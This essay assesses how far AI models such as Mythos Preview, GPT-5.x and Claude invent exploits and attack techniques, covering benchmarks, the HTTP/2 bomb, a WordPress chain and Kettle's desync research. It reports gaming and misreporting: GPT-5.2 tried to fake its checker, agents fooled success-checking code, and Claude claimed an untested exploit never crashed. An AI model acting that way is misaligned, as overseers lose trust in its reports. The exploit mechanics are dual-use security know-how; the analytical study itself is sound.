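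In the benchmark's 250 attempts on 50 kinds of crash, almost every successful run picked out the same two bugs as the most promising, so the 181 exploits don't represent 181 separate ideas. The benchmark also left out the sandbox that surrounds the engine in the real browser. The result therefore shows a large gain in reliability on one part of the problem, but provides little evidence about variety.

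Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused at each on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused 150 to 175 crashes on the first step and about 100 on the second, but only one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the first two steps and a handful on the next two, and took full control of ten programs. The scale measures how much power an attacker gains, and a model can reach the higher steps with entirely standard methods.

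Mythos Preview's exploit for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw gives a better idea of the work involved. The flaw was a plain buffer overflow in code where the usual mitigations happened not to apply. But the server ignored any request that lacked a value based on the machine's identity and start-up time. The model found another request, which the server answered for anybody, that revealed the identity and roughly the start-up time, so it didn't have to try billions of possibilities. The attack also needed over 1,000 bytes and only 200 would fit, so the model spread it over six requests. Carlini and colleagues consider the exploit rather standard, although both solutions took some resourcefulness.

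In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview chained two to four Linux flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account. In another test, it chose 40 of 100 known Linux flaws as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. People contributed more to one of the most dramatic results, a webpage that let its owner write to the visitor's operating system. The model found the browser primitives by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to extend the attack.

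### Two tests with known flaws

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 allow closer comparison. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They split exploitation into 16 capabilities and check each with a program rather than a human or AI judge. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the standard harness. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results.

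One of the 21 exploits bears directly on originality because Lee knew of no public information about its technique. He recognised the plan from a private discussion with an earlier exploit's author, in which they had "quickly dismissed" the same approach because it was so complex. Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, while the known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time.

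This resembles an unplanned rediscovery test. The model reached an idea that experts had thought of but never published, which counts against the claim that models can't find unwritten techniques. But the experts had only doubted that the plan was worth the effort, so the model's advantage over them was in carrying it out. It is also a single case, which Lee noticed afterwards.

Anthropic also tested its models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited all the contracts in a set of 12 real cases, stealing a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The amount stolen is better evidence of possible damage than of creativity, since an obvious mistake can expose any amount of money.

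ExploitGym is broader than the other two. Its 898 real flaws come from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to extend it into an exploit that retrieves a secret string. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues first tested the models with security mitigations off, then reran each model's successes with standard mitigations on.

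| Model | Flaws exploited, mitigations off | Still exploited, mitigations on | Secret strings retrieved by any route, mitigations off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |

Even the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the flaws. This result may understate the model's ability, because some of the flaws could be impossible to exploit and each agent had only one attempt. Longer runs helped Mythos Preview, which was still solving tasks well after two hours, but Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

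Mitigations eliminated most of the exploits, and Wang and colleagues report that the rest used known bypasses. This agrees with Heelan's finding on much larger programs. If the models had been able to invent general new bypasses, the mitigations should have eliminated fewer exploits.

The last column of the table shows that Mythos Preview retrieved 69 secret strings, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 90, without using the intended flaw, which the designers hadn't asked for. Usually the agent found a more powerful flaw nearby and switched to it. Less often, it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. Some of these agents may have memorized public flaws in old software, but Wang and colleagues also saw them reading unfamiliar code and, in a few runs, fuzzing it.

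In another case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. The agent worked out that the kind of object in the input mattered more than its value, and built a different object that the ordinary version also mishandled. It used this to gain full control, though the exploit failed with the mitigations on. The flaw became public after the model's training data ended, so that data probably did not include the answer.

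The comparison between companies is less exact than it appears in the table. Cheng and colleagues say that every model had the same prompt, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an additional instruction file. Only a Claude judge assessed Anthropic's runs. In a check against human experts, that judge made two mistakes in 58 cases, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated bug.

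### The HTTP/2 Bomb

The clearest examples of combining old ideas are attacks on web software. HTTP/2, a common protocol for loading websites, compresses the headers that describe each request. A browser sends a header once and can then refer to it with a single byte. In a "compression bomb", an attacker sends thousands of these one-byte references, and the server sets aside memory for each one. Another attack keeps a connection open by never letting the server finish its reply. Both attacks had been public for about ten years.

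Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*, from June 2026, describes an attack that combines two techniques. A "bomb" fills the server's memory, and an unfinished reply stops the server from freeing it. A home computer could make a vulnerable server unusable within seconds. The attack worked on five widely used server programs, including nginx and Apache.

The bomb also used nearly empty headers, which was new. Because earlier versions used large headers, many servers had been set up to limit the total size of headers after decompression. The nearly empty headers never reached that limit, but the server still used memory to track each one.

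SecurityWeek's *‘HTTP/2 Bomb’ Exploit Knocks Web Servers Offline in Seconds* describes the attack as a chain of known techniques, which makes it at least a new combination on the four-level scale. It is arguably also a new technique, because the nearly empty header gets past an established defence on several independently written servers, much as James Kettle's new triggers did for desync attacks. However, a human researcher had already achieved similar memory use on Apache in 2025, so the attack seems best described as a new combination that includes a modest new trick.

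Human experts had missed this attack. One of the writers at Calif had helped break an earlier form of header compression in 2012, and then reviewed the replacement that became part of HTTP/2. When he reread his notes, he found that he had never considered this attack, because he had concentrated on preventing the previous one. Calif calls the combination obvious in hindsight and knows of no person who had used it against these servers.

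It is less certain how much of the idea came from the model. Calif says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read the servers' code, recognised that the two attacks fitted together and built the combined attack. But Calif also credits its researcher Quang Luong with discovering the exploit, and doesn't say what he asked Codex to do. If he asked it to combine known attacks on HTTP/2, rather than just to examine the servers, a good part of the idea came from him.

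### The WordPress chain

Adam Kues of Searchlight Cyber found the WordPress chain of July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the prompt is public. He explains how he found the chain in the company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites, and Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls this the first critical flaw in nearly a decade that let a stranger run code through WordPress's core software.

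Kues chose WordPress as the target and adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published after the model solved a well-known mathematical problem. He told the model that WordPress contained a way for an anonymous visitor to take control, although he didn't know of one. He also told it to run up to four agents at once for at least six hours, keep a list of the approaches they were trying, and redirect them when too many converged on one idea. He withheld the code's change history so that the model couldn't look for hints there. He suggested general areas to explore, such as file uploads and caching, but no particular flaw.

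The model found that WordPress lets a visitor bundle several requests into one. WordPress checks all the requests before carrying them out, using two lists whose entries should line up. A malformed request was added to only one of the lists, so every later entry was off by one place. WordPress could then check a request against the rules for one operation but carry out a different operation. This let unchecked text reach the database, a flaw known as SQL injection.

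As with the OpenBSD flaw, the route looked blocked at first, because WordPress did not allow bundles to include the type of request that the injection needed. But this restriction was one of the checks that the slipped lists could evade. The model put one bundle inside another and used the same flaw twice, first to get past the restriction and then to reach the database.

Kues then asked whether the model could turn this into full control. He first thought of stealing passwords, but WordPress stores them only in scrambled form. About four hours later, the model had found a different method. An attacker could make WordPress treat invented posts as real while it handled a request. One of these posts caused WordPress to act briefly with an administrator's authority, and another made it process the original request again during that time. The request included an instruction to create a new administrator,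 which WordPress had rejected the first time but now carried out.

The work took just over ten hours and about $25 of Kues's subscription. Three steps astonished him: the bundle inside a bundle, the use of invented posts to act with an administrator's authority, and the replayed request. He had thought only humans could come up with such things. He is confident that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI. That is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, and Searchlight Cyber sells a service that alerts customers to the flaws its researchers find.

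The WordPress chain is a new combination, and more elaborate than the Rails attack. Both exploit features that work reasonably on their own, though the WordPress chain also needed two ordinary coding mistakes. Its later steps are specific to WordPress, so it doesn't give attackers a technique they could use elsewhere. Other people were also able to find one of its parts, the SQL injection flaw, which Wordfence's *WordPress Core 6.9* credits to three other researchers.

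The model's broad knowledge and its ability to try repeatedly with little effort probably helped here. PentesterLab (2026) notes that a researcher would have to understand several distant parts of the software and keep exploring long after the original bug was worth reporting.

Calif soon extended the attack to take over the whole server as well as WordPress. According to Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, this would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks, but it took under an hour with Codex. In this case, people supplied the plan. They knew of an old, unfixed flaw in the PHP language and a recent one in Linux, and they knew that such attacks had followed much the same course since 2009. Calif concludes that the key skill is now "knowing what is possible", and wonders how people will learn it if models do the work that used to teach it.

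### The nginx exploits

In Calif's earlier work on nginx, people made the inventive choices while building the exploit itself. Claude had found a flaw in a feature that lets visitors copy files within a shared folder, and had produced an input that crashed the server. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* describes how three people then worked on the exploit in separate sessions with Claude.

Claude's first exploit let an attacker write any file to the server. It worked only if the server accepted paths through folders twenty levels deep, with names of about 200 characters, and few real servers would. The researchers therefore suggested copying an existing private file into a folder from which the attacker could download it, instead of writing a new file. One session of Claude called this impossible, but another produced a working exploit on its first try.

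Later, the researchers questioned whether the deep folders were necessary. They asked Claude to find a path that nginx would treat as long but the operating system would treat as short. Claude tried several tricks that failed, then found one that worked if the server's owner had changed a single setting.

The researchers also caught Claude's mistakes. Claude had claimed, without checking, that the second exploit never crashed the server. When they made it test all 16 possible positions in memory, two caused a crash.

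According to Calif, Claude tended to pursue the most powerful result even when it depended on unlikely conditions. The two decisions that made the flaw dangerous in practice came from people. Claude could test such ideas faster than people could but "didn't generate them". Calif suggests that nobody may have told Claude that an exploit should work on other people's servers as well as on the test machine.

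Kues's prompt did include an instruction like that. He required an attack on a typical installation because he had seen models "cheat" by assuming unlikely settings. His model then got past several obstacles without further suggestions. But it was also a different, later model, with more time and several agents, so we can't tell from the two cases how much of the improvement came from the instruction.

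Other reports of exploiting Chrome are more like the nginx work. Calif's researchers say in *Journey to Root, Episode I* that they tried to be the main source of ideas, direction and checking, and used AI for repetitive procedures. A researcher at Hacktron had Claude Opus write an exploit for the old version of Chrome inside the Discord app, which he chose partly because its main window had no sandbox. He thought exploiting harder apps was possible in theory, but he ran out of patience with "hand-holding" the model. Kues also says AI still handles some decisions poorly, including which software to investigate, how long to persist and when to change direction.

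### When an agent can check its own work

Heelan attributes the success of exploit-writing agents to two conditions. The agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to learn from its failures. It also needs a fast, accurate way to check its solutions automatically. Where both conditions hold, he expects an organisation's computing budget to matter more than the number of hackers it employs. On his own harder tasks, spending more kept producing solutions, and his budget ran out before he found the models' limit.

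Exploits are well suited to automatic checking because they make a program do something it otherwise couldn't. For example, QuickJS has no normal way to open a network connection, so if running an exploit opens one, the exploit has worked, however strange its method. The model can therefore try ideas that an expert would reject, such as the plan Lee and his colleague had dismissed.

But an agent may satisfy the check without doing what its designer wanted. In one of Heelan's tasks, a second AI model checked that each exploit contained no fixed memory addresses. GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that contacted this model with a fake that always reported success. That was inventive in its own way, but it wasn't an exploit for QuickJS. The secret strings in ExploitGym had a similar weakness, so Wang and colleagues added a judge.

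There is often no good way to confirm a flaw in a program's logic, such as the web shop's. Carlini and colleagues say that they lose their nearly perfect means of validation for such flaws. But the WordPress chain shows that how easily a result can be checked depends on the goal as well as the flaw. The slipped lists were a mistake in logic, but Kues had defined success as reading a particular protected file, which is easy to test.

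A check also covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. Claude's first nginx exploit passed its test, but the test couldn't show that hardly any real server had the folders it needed. Someone who knows what real servers look like has to build that knowledge into the check or judge the result afterwards.

Heelan also points out that an intruder in a live network can't find a working attack by trial and error, because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation. An agent can fail a thousand times against its own copy of QuickJS and use only the attempt that works, so his experiment provides little evidence about moving through a company's network, keeping access or copying out data undetected. Agents did break into real systems during tests in 2026, and WatchGuard's *OpenAI's Models Go Rogue* discusses the best-known incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging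 Face.

Heelan suggests looking for signs of progress in the work of engineers who keep large computer systems running. Like hackers inside a network, they can make irreversible mistakes, such as deleting the main database. If companies start selling general-purpose agents that can do this job without people, he thinks the same models will probably be able to operate inside a network they have broken into.

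## Inventing new attack techniques

The WordPress and nginx exploits each attacked one program, whereas an attack technique has to work on many targets. The best-documented attempt to have AI invent a technique is James Kettle's HTTP Terminator, which he presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The system proposed new forms of desync attack and tried them on real websites. It also logged the steps that led to each finding, so readers of Kettle's paper can separate much of what the model contributed from what he did himself.

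### A subject he could judge

In a desync attack, a website's front-end and back-end servers place the end of a request at different points in the data on their shared connection. Suppose an attacker sends a request with a 30-byte body. The front-end forwards it as one request, but something unusual in it makes the back-end process it as if it had no body. The back-end then treats the 30 bytes as a second request and sends two responses, although the front-end forwarded only one request. The front-end gives the extra response to the next visitor, whose own response goes to the visitor after that, and so on. This is called response queue poisoning, and an attacker who keeps sending requests will receive other people's pages, often with the credentials that keep those people logged in.

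HTTP request smuggling is more than twenty years old. Klein (2020), in *HTTP Request Smuggling In 2020*, traces it to a 2005 paper he wrote with Chaim Linhart, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin, and recalls that little happened for almost a decade. Regis Leroy revived interest in 2015, and Kettle took up the subject later. The HTTP Terminator was therefore looking for new attacks in an existing class, as Kettle had done for years. Some of these are also easy to find. HTTP/1.1, the version of the web's protocol that makes these attacks possible, has thousands of implementations, and Kettle wrote in 2025 that finding differences between them "is not hard".

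Kettle expected critics to say that the system's discoveries weren't original, so he chose the subject he was best qualified to judge. He had spent four years on desync attacks and given four conference talks about them. In PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), he writes that he would know if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery.

His choice also suited an automated system, because a program can detect whether a desync attack has worked and detailed public documents describe how web servers should behave. Kettle advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to pick a topic where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult. Success with desync attacks is therefore weak evidence of how AI would do on such topics.

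He counts four things as novel desync research: new triggers, new patterns (general ways two servers come to read a request differently), new classes of desync, and new ways of turning a desync into a harmful attack. A new class of desync is narrower than a new class at the top of the four-level scale, because it is still a desync.

Kettle adds two conditions. First, a trigger that works on several different server programs is probably a significant discovery, while one that works on a single program may only exploit a programmer's mistake. On the four-level scale, the first kind would be a new technique and the second a new instance. Second, he treats every idea as only a lead until it works on somebody else's live website, because AI can easily find oddities in one server's code that have no effect in any realistic combination of servers. He published these conditions together with his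 results, so readers can't check that he chose them beforehand. But the second condition is strict, and it excluded one of his own most interesting findings.

### Rediscovering an unpublished method

Before building the system, Kettle looked for a task that was hard for the best models. He chose a method he had invented and tested but never published, which he calls the protocol ruler. It reveals whether a front-end server alters requests before passing them to the back-end, which the attacker can't see directly. Almost all servers reject a header (one of the labelled lines at the top of a request) if it is too long, so the attacker can use the length limit to measure the change. Suppose the back-end's limit is 1,000 characters. If the longest header the attacker can send without rejection contains two unusual characters and 990 ordinary ones, the front-end must have turned the two unusual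 characters into ten.

Kettle first asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect that a front-end server was transforming input. Their success rate was 0%. He then narrowed the question to non-standard characters in headers and ruled out an obvious answer, finding a page that repeats the header back to the sender. This raised the rate to 5%.

Next he gave the models a hint by describing one of his own tricks from two years earlier, which he had adapted to create the protocol ruler. The older trick compared a server's response times for a valid internet name and for one that was a character too long. He expected the hint to help, but the success rate fell back to 0%. Both methods exploit a length limit, but the older one also measures time, and the models copied that part instead and kept proposing timing attacks.

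Shortly before publishing, Kettle repeated the test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the version with the hint succeeded 30% of the time. Later models therefore seem to have partly overcome the tendency to fix on the wrong part of a hint. Kettle says the hint now "boosts" the success rate but doesn't give the rate without it, so some of the improvement may come from newer models being better at the problem in general. He also doesn't say how many attempts any of the percentages are based on.

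Some models found an unwritten method 5% of the time without any hint about how it worked. This bears on the argument that models can't match the best researchers because the best methods were never written down. However, Kettle knew the answer when he reworded the question, and he had already decided which problem was worth solving and which obvious answer to exclude. A researcher looking for an unknown method would have to make those choices without knowing the answer. Someone would also have to recognize the one good answer in about twenty.

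In his paper's abstract, he promises discoveries that needed close work between human and AI, or that were "beyond AI's reach entirely", citing "a powerful undisclosed recon technique" as an example. If this technique is the protocol ruler, AI could reach it some of the time in his own test.

### From 138 specifications to 30,000 triggers

For the desync project, Kettle first asked a model for requests that would expose certain kinds of bug in web servers, specifying "novel techniques only". He left out the words "desync" and "smuggling" to avoid steering the model toward the existing literature. By his account, this "failed spectacularly". The first request the model produced declared two conflicting lengths, a known technique, and many of the others looked like copies of his own published research.

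The best of these early triggers weren't original either, but they were obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought they were. Kettle calls this a hazard for anyone who uses AI to explore an unfamiliar subject. It is also a reason to distrust claims that AI has invented something when they come from people who don't know the field well.

Kettle's solution was to give the model a different starting point each time. Security researchers have long looked for ideas in RFCs, the public documents that specify how internet protocols work. He collected 138 of them, covering the web and email, and split them into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. He gave the model one fragment at a time and told it to come up with one to five triggers inspired by it. After he removed duplicates, 30,000 triggers remained, about two per fragment.

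One fragment, for example, came from the rules for secure connections and required a browser to include two particular items when sending data early. The model wrote a request that mentioned early data but left out the other item. This caused a desync on only one live website, which ran an unusual combination of two companies' servers.

Kettle gives two reasons for using such small fragments. Models focus on whatever is in the prompt, so every extra sentence may lead them to a familiar idea, as the timing trick did. Thousands of different fragments also produce more varied ideas than the same prompt sent 10,000 times. RFCs are especially useful as a source because their rules apply to everyone who writes a web server, so an idea based on one rule may work against several programs.

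This explanation is plausible, but Kettle doesn't report testing the same model with longer passages on the same task. Bajaj and colleagues similarly had the impression that agents working on Windows drivers made more interesting guesses before reading the code, but they didn't measure this either.

Much of the variety came from the documents and from Kettle's decision to cut them into fragments, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit for it. Carlini's team similarly made its agents search different places by giving each one a different file. The model turned obscure rules into specific attacks that a program could test, which a person could also do, though hardly anyone would do it 15,000 times.

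### Tests on live websites

Kettle tested the triggers on 30,000 websites whose owners allow security testing through bug bounty programmes or published policies on reporting flaws. The system ran around the clock and sent each site less than one request per second.

To test a trigger, the system chose an ordinary request that always received the same response. It sent the trigger over one connection and the ordinary request over another. If the ordinary request received a different response, the trigger had probably interfered with it. The system then combined the trigger with known forms of desync attack to see whether it could control the change.

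The first part of this test didn't specify what the changed response should look like, so it could detect kinds of error its designer had never heard of, which the tools that confirm memory corruption can't do. Kettle considers evaluation the most important part of such a system. A test that is too loose buries real discoveries in false alarms, while an overly specific one finds only what its designer expected.

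The system also altered triggers at random and combined them. If it ran long enough, it would try over a billion variations on every website. This part resembles ordinary fuzzing and needs no creativity from a language model.

The tests found about 700 vulnerable targets. One successful trigger came from a rule about requests that combine an old version of HTTP with a header describing how the body is encoded. The header's most common value was the obvious one to try, but the model also produced a rarer one, which worked on quite a few sites, including one belonging to the US government. Kettle passed this trigger to Paolo Arnolfo, the hacker known as sw33tLie, who used it to reach an airport's internal pages about flights, passengers and luggage. The flaw was in BIG-IP, a product made by F5.

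The trigger that compromised the most systems came from a sentence about responses that return several separate pieces of a file. These responses are marked by a value in the Content-Type header, which tells the recipient what kind of content a message contains. The model put this value in a request and hid the attack after the end of the last piece. Kettle says this would have been a new desync pattern, but it didn't work on any target. The same value did work with a standard form of the attack, which affected several server programs and exposed over 200 websites, including an American bank's.

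So the more original part of the model's idea failed, and the rest worked when combined with a known method. But Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, because it concerned responses and he had never seen Content-Type cause a desync. By his own criteria, the trigger is a significant discovery, and on the four-level scale it is a new technique.

Other triggers are less clearly the model's achievement. Kettle's slides from 2025 describe an earlier tool that applied every known disguise to a list of headers and also tried duplicating them. As far as the slides show, it contained no language model. He credited the concept to another researcher, Daniel Thatcher. Several of the HTTP Terminator's successful triggers use headers from that list. The Content-Type trigger is better evidence that the language model added something, because that header isn't on the list.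 Kettle doesn't report testing the older tool on the same 30,000 websites, so it's unclear how many of the 700 targets he could have found without a model.

### Turning a trigger into an attack

A trigger shows only that two servers disagree. To prove that an attacker could do harm, Kettle gave AI agents his own tool for sending requests and had them attempt response queue poisoning on the vulnerable sites. He chose this attack over easier ones because researchers had studied it less.

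He describes the models' understanding of desync exploitation as "terrible". Even the most powerful ones made the mistakes of poorly trained beginners. For example, they sent several requests over one connection and mistook the several responses for evidence of a vulnerability, although this is how HTTP/1.1 normally works. Explaining the mistake in the prompt didn't help. When he removed the setting that caused it, the agents concluded that the attack was impossible and gave up.

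Kettle therefore gave them a fake version of the setting that did nothing. He also renamed the attack "Victim Response Theft", because the word "poisoning" led agents to treat any change to a victim's response as a success. Finally, he used ordinary code to check whether an attack had worked and prevented the agents from editing it. The agents found ways to fool this code at first, but after he blocked those workarounds, the system produced no false positives.

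A human expert who proposes a trigger usually has some idea of why it might work. The models could produce useful triggers while getting basic facts about the attack wrong, which suggests that many of the triggers were closer to Donald Campbell's blind variations than to educated guesses. On Campbell's view, blind variations can still be creative.

Response queue poisoning often fails even on a vulnerable site. When the back-end sends two responses at once, the front-end may detect the extra data and close the connection before the second response reaches anyone. The only known workaround was to send a very large number of requests as fast as possible, which often failed too and could take the site offline.

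Kettle asked an agent for ways to make the attack more reliable. It listed sixteen, such as pausing partway through a request or choosing a page that the back-end takes longer to produce. The system tested all of them on every target, and one proved useful. In this "dangling-byte" technique, the attacker leaves the hidden request one byte short. The back-end waits for the missing byte and gets it only when the next visitor's request arrives, so it produces the second response when the front-end is expecting one. Kettle reports that this was extremely effective wherever the back-end accepted any type of request.

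Making a server wait is an old trick. The HTTP/2 Bomb also relied on stalling, which TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* compares to Slowloris, an earlier method of tying up a server. The dangling byte is new because it uses an unfinished request to time the second response, and it counts as a technique because it works on many targets. It is probably the experiment's best example of an idea that came from the model. Kettle chose the problem and built the test, but by his account the agent proposed the solution and the system confirmed it automatically.

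Some of the other fifteen ideas may have been good. Kettle was surprised that none of them worked and was about to investigate when he turned to something else. Faults in his software caused the system to miss working triggers elsewhere, so one success in sixteen does not reliably measure how often the agent's ideas were good.

### Discoveries that lead to others

Kettle calls the last stage the cascade. When he makes a discovery, he asks how to detect similar behaviour elsewhere and whether its cause allows other attacks. He had always done this without thinking about it, and he learned how important it was only from the system's logs. The cascade helps with originality because nobody else has the new discovery to draw inspiration from.

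Kettle's first example began when a bug in his own software garbled one of the model's requests, which made an investment website leak some of its memory. The system had no check for memory leaks, and it reported this one only because the site's response also happened to change in a way that looked like a desync. Kettle realised that the system must be missing other dangerous behaviour, so he added a check for responses that mixed readable text with other data.

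The new check led him to a server that answered one request with two responses. He considers this "response forking" a new class of desync because it doesn't depend on a disagreement about length. But he couldn't use it to attack that site, so by his own standard it remains a lead.

While looking for a server where it would work, he added two more checks. One of them flagged a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, which its developers have since patched. The trigger came from a request in which the model had not followed its instructions and had attempted a different kind of attack. A random alteration by the evaluation program and a suitable test message happened to turn that request into a desync.

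As Kettle says, none of this was autonomous. Several of the unusual results came from accidents. Kettle worked out what they might mean and oversaw each change to the checks. Human researchers also benefit from accidents, and much of the creativity in this example lies in how he responded to them.

He then tried to automate this stage too. The system gave a model the evidence for each finding, together with the fragment that had inspired it. The model had to propose one to three explanations, consider whether any of them had wider security implications, and extrapolate as far as it could. It made small, useful connections, but even with heavy prompting it struggled to make larger jumps that Kettle could see. He got a little more from it by replying, "You're not thinking big enough".

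The model's explanations led to some new desync triggers, which the system tested automatically with modest results. Kettle suspects that the original 30,000 had already covered most of the possibilities. The explanations also produced ideas for other kinds of attack, a feature he had added as an afterthought. He reviewed these ideas by hand and regards three of them as valuable.

Two of the three ideas are still unproven. In one, a server copies part of a visitor's request into the first line of its response, which might confuse the front-end. In the other, a server labels part of a page as the whole page, so a cache (a store of pages for later visitors) might save the wrong content. The third idea was Shared-Parser Confusion.

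### Shared-Parser Confusion

Requests and responses have a similar format, so a programmer may use the same code to read both. But some features belong only in responses. If the code doesn't check which kind of message it is reading, an attacker can put one of these features in a request and the server will act on it.

The model reached this idea by explaining the Content-Type trigger. It noted that the rule about pieces of a file "was written for responses", and that a parser (code that reads and interprets messages) handling both requests and responses would misapply the rule to requests. In some runs, it also concluded that an attacker might exploit *any* response feature by putting it in a request.

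Kettle saw that this applied well beyond desync attacks. It also explained some behaviour that had puzzled him, such as servers processing a Set-Cookie header in a request. Websites normally send that header in responses, to store a cookie in the visitor's browser. He now ranks Shared-Parser Confusion among the project's most significant discoveries.

The model evidently supplied more than a random variation. It wrote the trigger, explained why it worked, and sometimes produced the generalisation. Kettle had told it to explain and extrapolate, but his published prompt doesn't mention shared code. Kettle recognised which of the model's ideas was important, connected it with his earlier observations, and searched for previous work. He says the discovery wasn't fully autonomous and that neither he nor the system would have made it alone.

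The model produced the idea only some of the time, but this doesn't count much against its creativity, since people don't have their best ideas reliably either. A bigger problem is that the system had no automatic way to recognise a good idea of this kind. A test can show whether a trigger changes another visitor's response, but "any response feature could be exploited" is a general claim about how people write servers and can't be checked the same way. An expert with a decade of research experience had to pick out the valuable idea, which is the step Margaret Boden expected would be hard for computers.

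When Kettle searched for earlier work, the nearest technique he found was in *Confusion Attacks*, Orange Tsai's 2024 study of the Apache web server. He considers the overlap partial, because Orange Tsai concentrated on Apache and didn't develop the technique into a class of attack that works across different servers. The study had been public for about two years, so it may have been in the model's training data. If it was, the generalisation would still have value, but it would be a shorter step from published work than it first appears.

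PortSwigger's descriptions of the discovery also vary. Kettle's paper calls it a "novel attack concept", while PortSwigger's summary calls it "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". There is a good case for the stronger description, because letting response rules affect requests is a mistake developers can make in many programs, and it can have effects other than desyncs. No other known AI discovery in hacking comes as close to the highest level of novelty.

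However, Kettle's paper demonstrates a harmful attack with only one response feature, the Content-Type value. It mentions servers that process Set-Cookie headers in requests but doesn't show an attack using this behaviour. Kettle predicts that the concept will lead to many notable attacks over the next few years. If other researchers exploit several unrelated response features this way, the claim to a new class will be much stronger. Until then, the evidence establishes a new technique and a promising general explanation for it.

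### How autonomous the discoveries were

Kettle says AI can "absolutely" do novel security research autonomously. He says the HTTP Terminator autonomously invented and proved many new triggers, one new pattern and one new way of exploiting desyncs, the dangling byte.

The new pattern is the most doubtful of these. It is a request that includes its correct length twice. Some servers behaved as though the length were zero, although they might be expected to handle matching values without trouble. Requests with conflicting lengths were already familiar.

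Kettle describes a lot of human help in finding this pattern. The company BeyondTrust had asked him how to reproduce a flaw in its products, and while designing a test he thought of a new check for the HTTP Terminator. The check flagged a Meta server, but only because of a bug. Kettle investigated by hand and noticed how the server treated matching lengths. He told Arnolfo and another collaborator, Francesco Mariani, who scanned for the same behaviour and broke into a login server at a different organisation.

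Kettle then wondered why his own system had missed that server, and discovered that a bug in his software had been breaking every request of this type. After he fixed it, the system began using triggers the model had invented months earlier. One worked on most of a bank's public systems, and while proving this, the system accidentally stole a live access key.

The model had therefore invented the triggers by itself, but people demonstrated the attack first. It would be unfair to count all their work against the system, since some of it only repaired Kettle's mistake, and the system might well have found the attack unaided if he had not made it. But the system ran for months without noticing the mistake. "Autonomously invented" is a reasonable description, but "autonomously invented and proved" omits the human work that made the proof possible.

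Human choices influenced every other result too. Kettle selected the subject, the documents and the size of the fragments, wrote the tests, and decided which unusual responses deserved attention. None of these choices contained the dangling byte or the Content-Type trigger, so they aren't evidence that he supplied those ideas. But the whole design copied his own research method, so the experiment tested a model within one expert's method, and the results can't be credited to a model working alone. When he simply asked a model for novel techniques, it mostly repeated old ones.

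Hughes writes that WIRED's coverage highlighted the cascade as the stage where human experience and intuition still mattered most. Kettle agrees about the facts but presents the system as a researcher in its own right and humans as "a massive power amplifier" for it. His description fits the triggers and the dangling byte, which the system could find while he did other things. The view Hughes attributes to WIRED fits Shared-Parser Confusion better, because that discovery required human input.

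Kettle was also the only judge of what was new. Few people know the subject as well, and he reported evidence against his own claims, including the failed prompts, the software faults and Orange Tsai's earlier work. But he knew which ideas had come from his system, and he wanted the project to succeed. He could compare the ideas only with published work and his own memory, so he could not rule out that another hacker was already using some of them privately. According to PortSwigger, Kettle also runs the field's annual list of the top ten new web hacking techniques, so the list would not provide an independent second opinion.

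PortSwigger has a commercial interest in both halves of his conclusion. Before the conference, Kettle and his colleague Daf Stuttard discussed the project in a paid-for interview, *Sponsored: James Kettle built an AI hacker*, which was billed as explaining how the research would be "productised into Burp Suite", the company's main product. Kettle considers the HTTP Terminator unsuitable for commercial use, so it has not become part of Burp AT, PortSwigger's new AI testing product. But it influenced Burp AT's design, and customers regularly receive its most valuable discoveries. Hughes concludes that AI works much better with purpose-built security tools and that expert judgement still matters. That conclusion suits PortSwigger, which sells such tools to experts, but the details in Kettle's paper support it.

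### Confirmation by others

Outsiders have confirmed some of the vulnerabilities. The bank traced its problem to a misconfigured Citrix product, and the flaw in Apache Traffic Server has a public identifier. These confirmations show that the attacks worked, but not that the ideas behind them were new or that a model produced them first.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiment or used the system to invent techniques in another area. The best-known later use is PortSwigger's own, in Burp AT and in updates to three of its existing tools. Kettle has released the source code and a plan for adapting it. The plan starts with choosing an objective and a way to evaluate ideas, followed by sources of inspiration and ways to feed discoveries back into the system. His example is a search for new race conditions (flaws that occur when two things happen in a particular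 order), using programmers' questions on Stack Overflow as inspiration. A replication on such a topic by somebody with less experience than Kettle would help show how much of his success depended on him.

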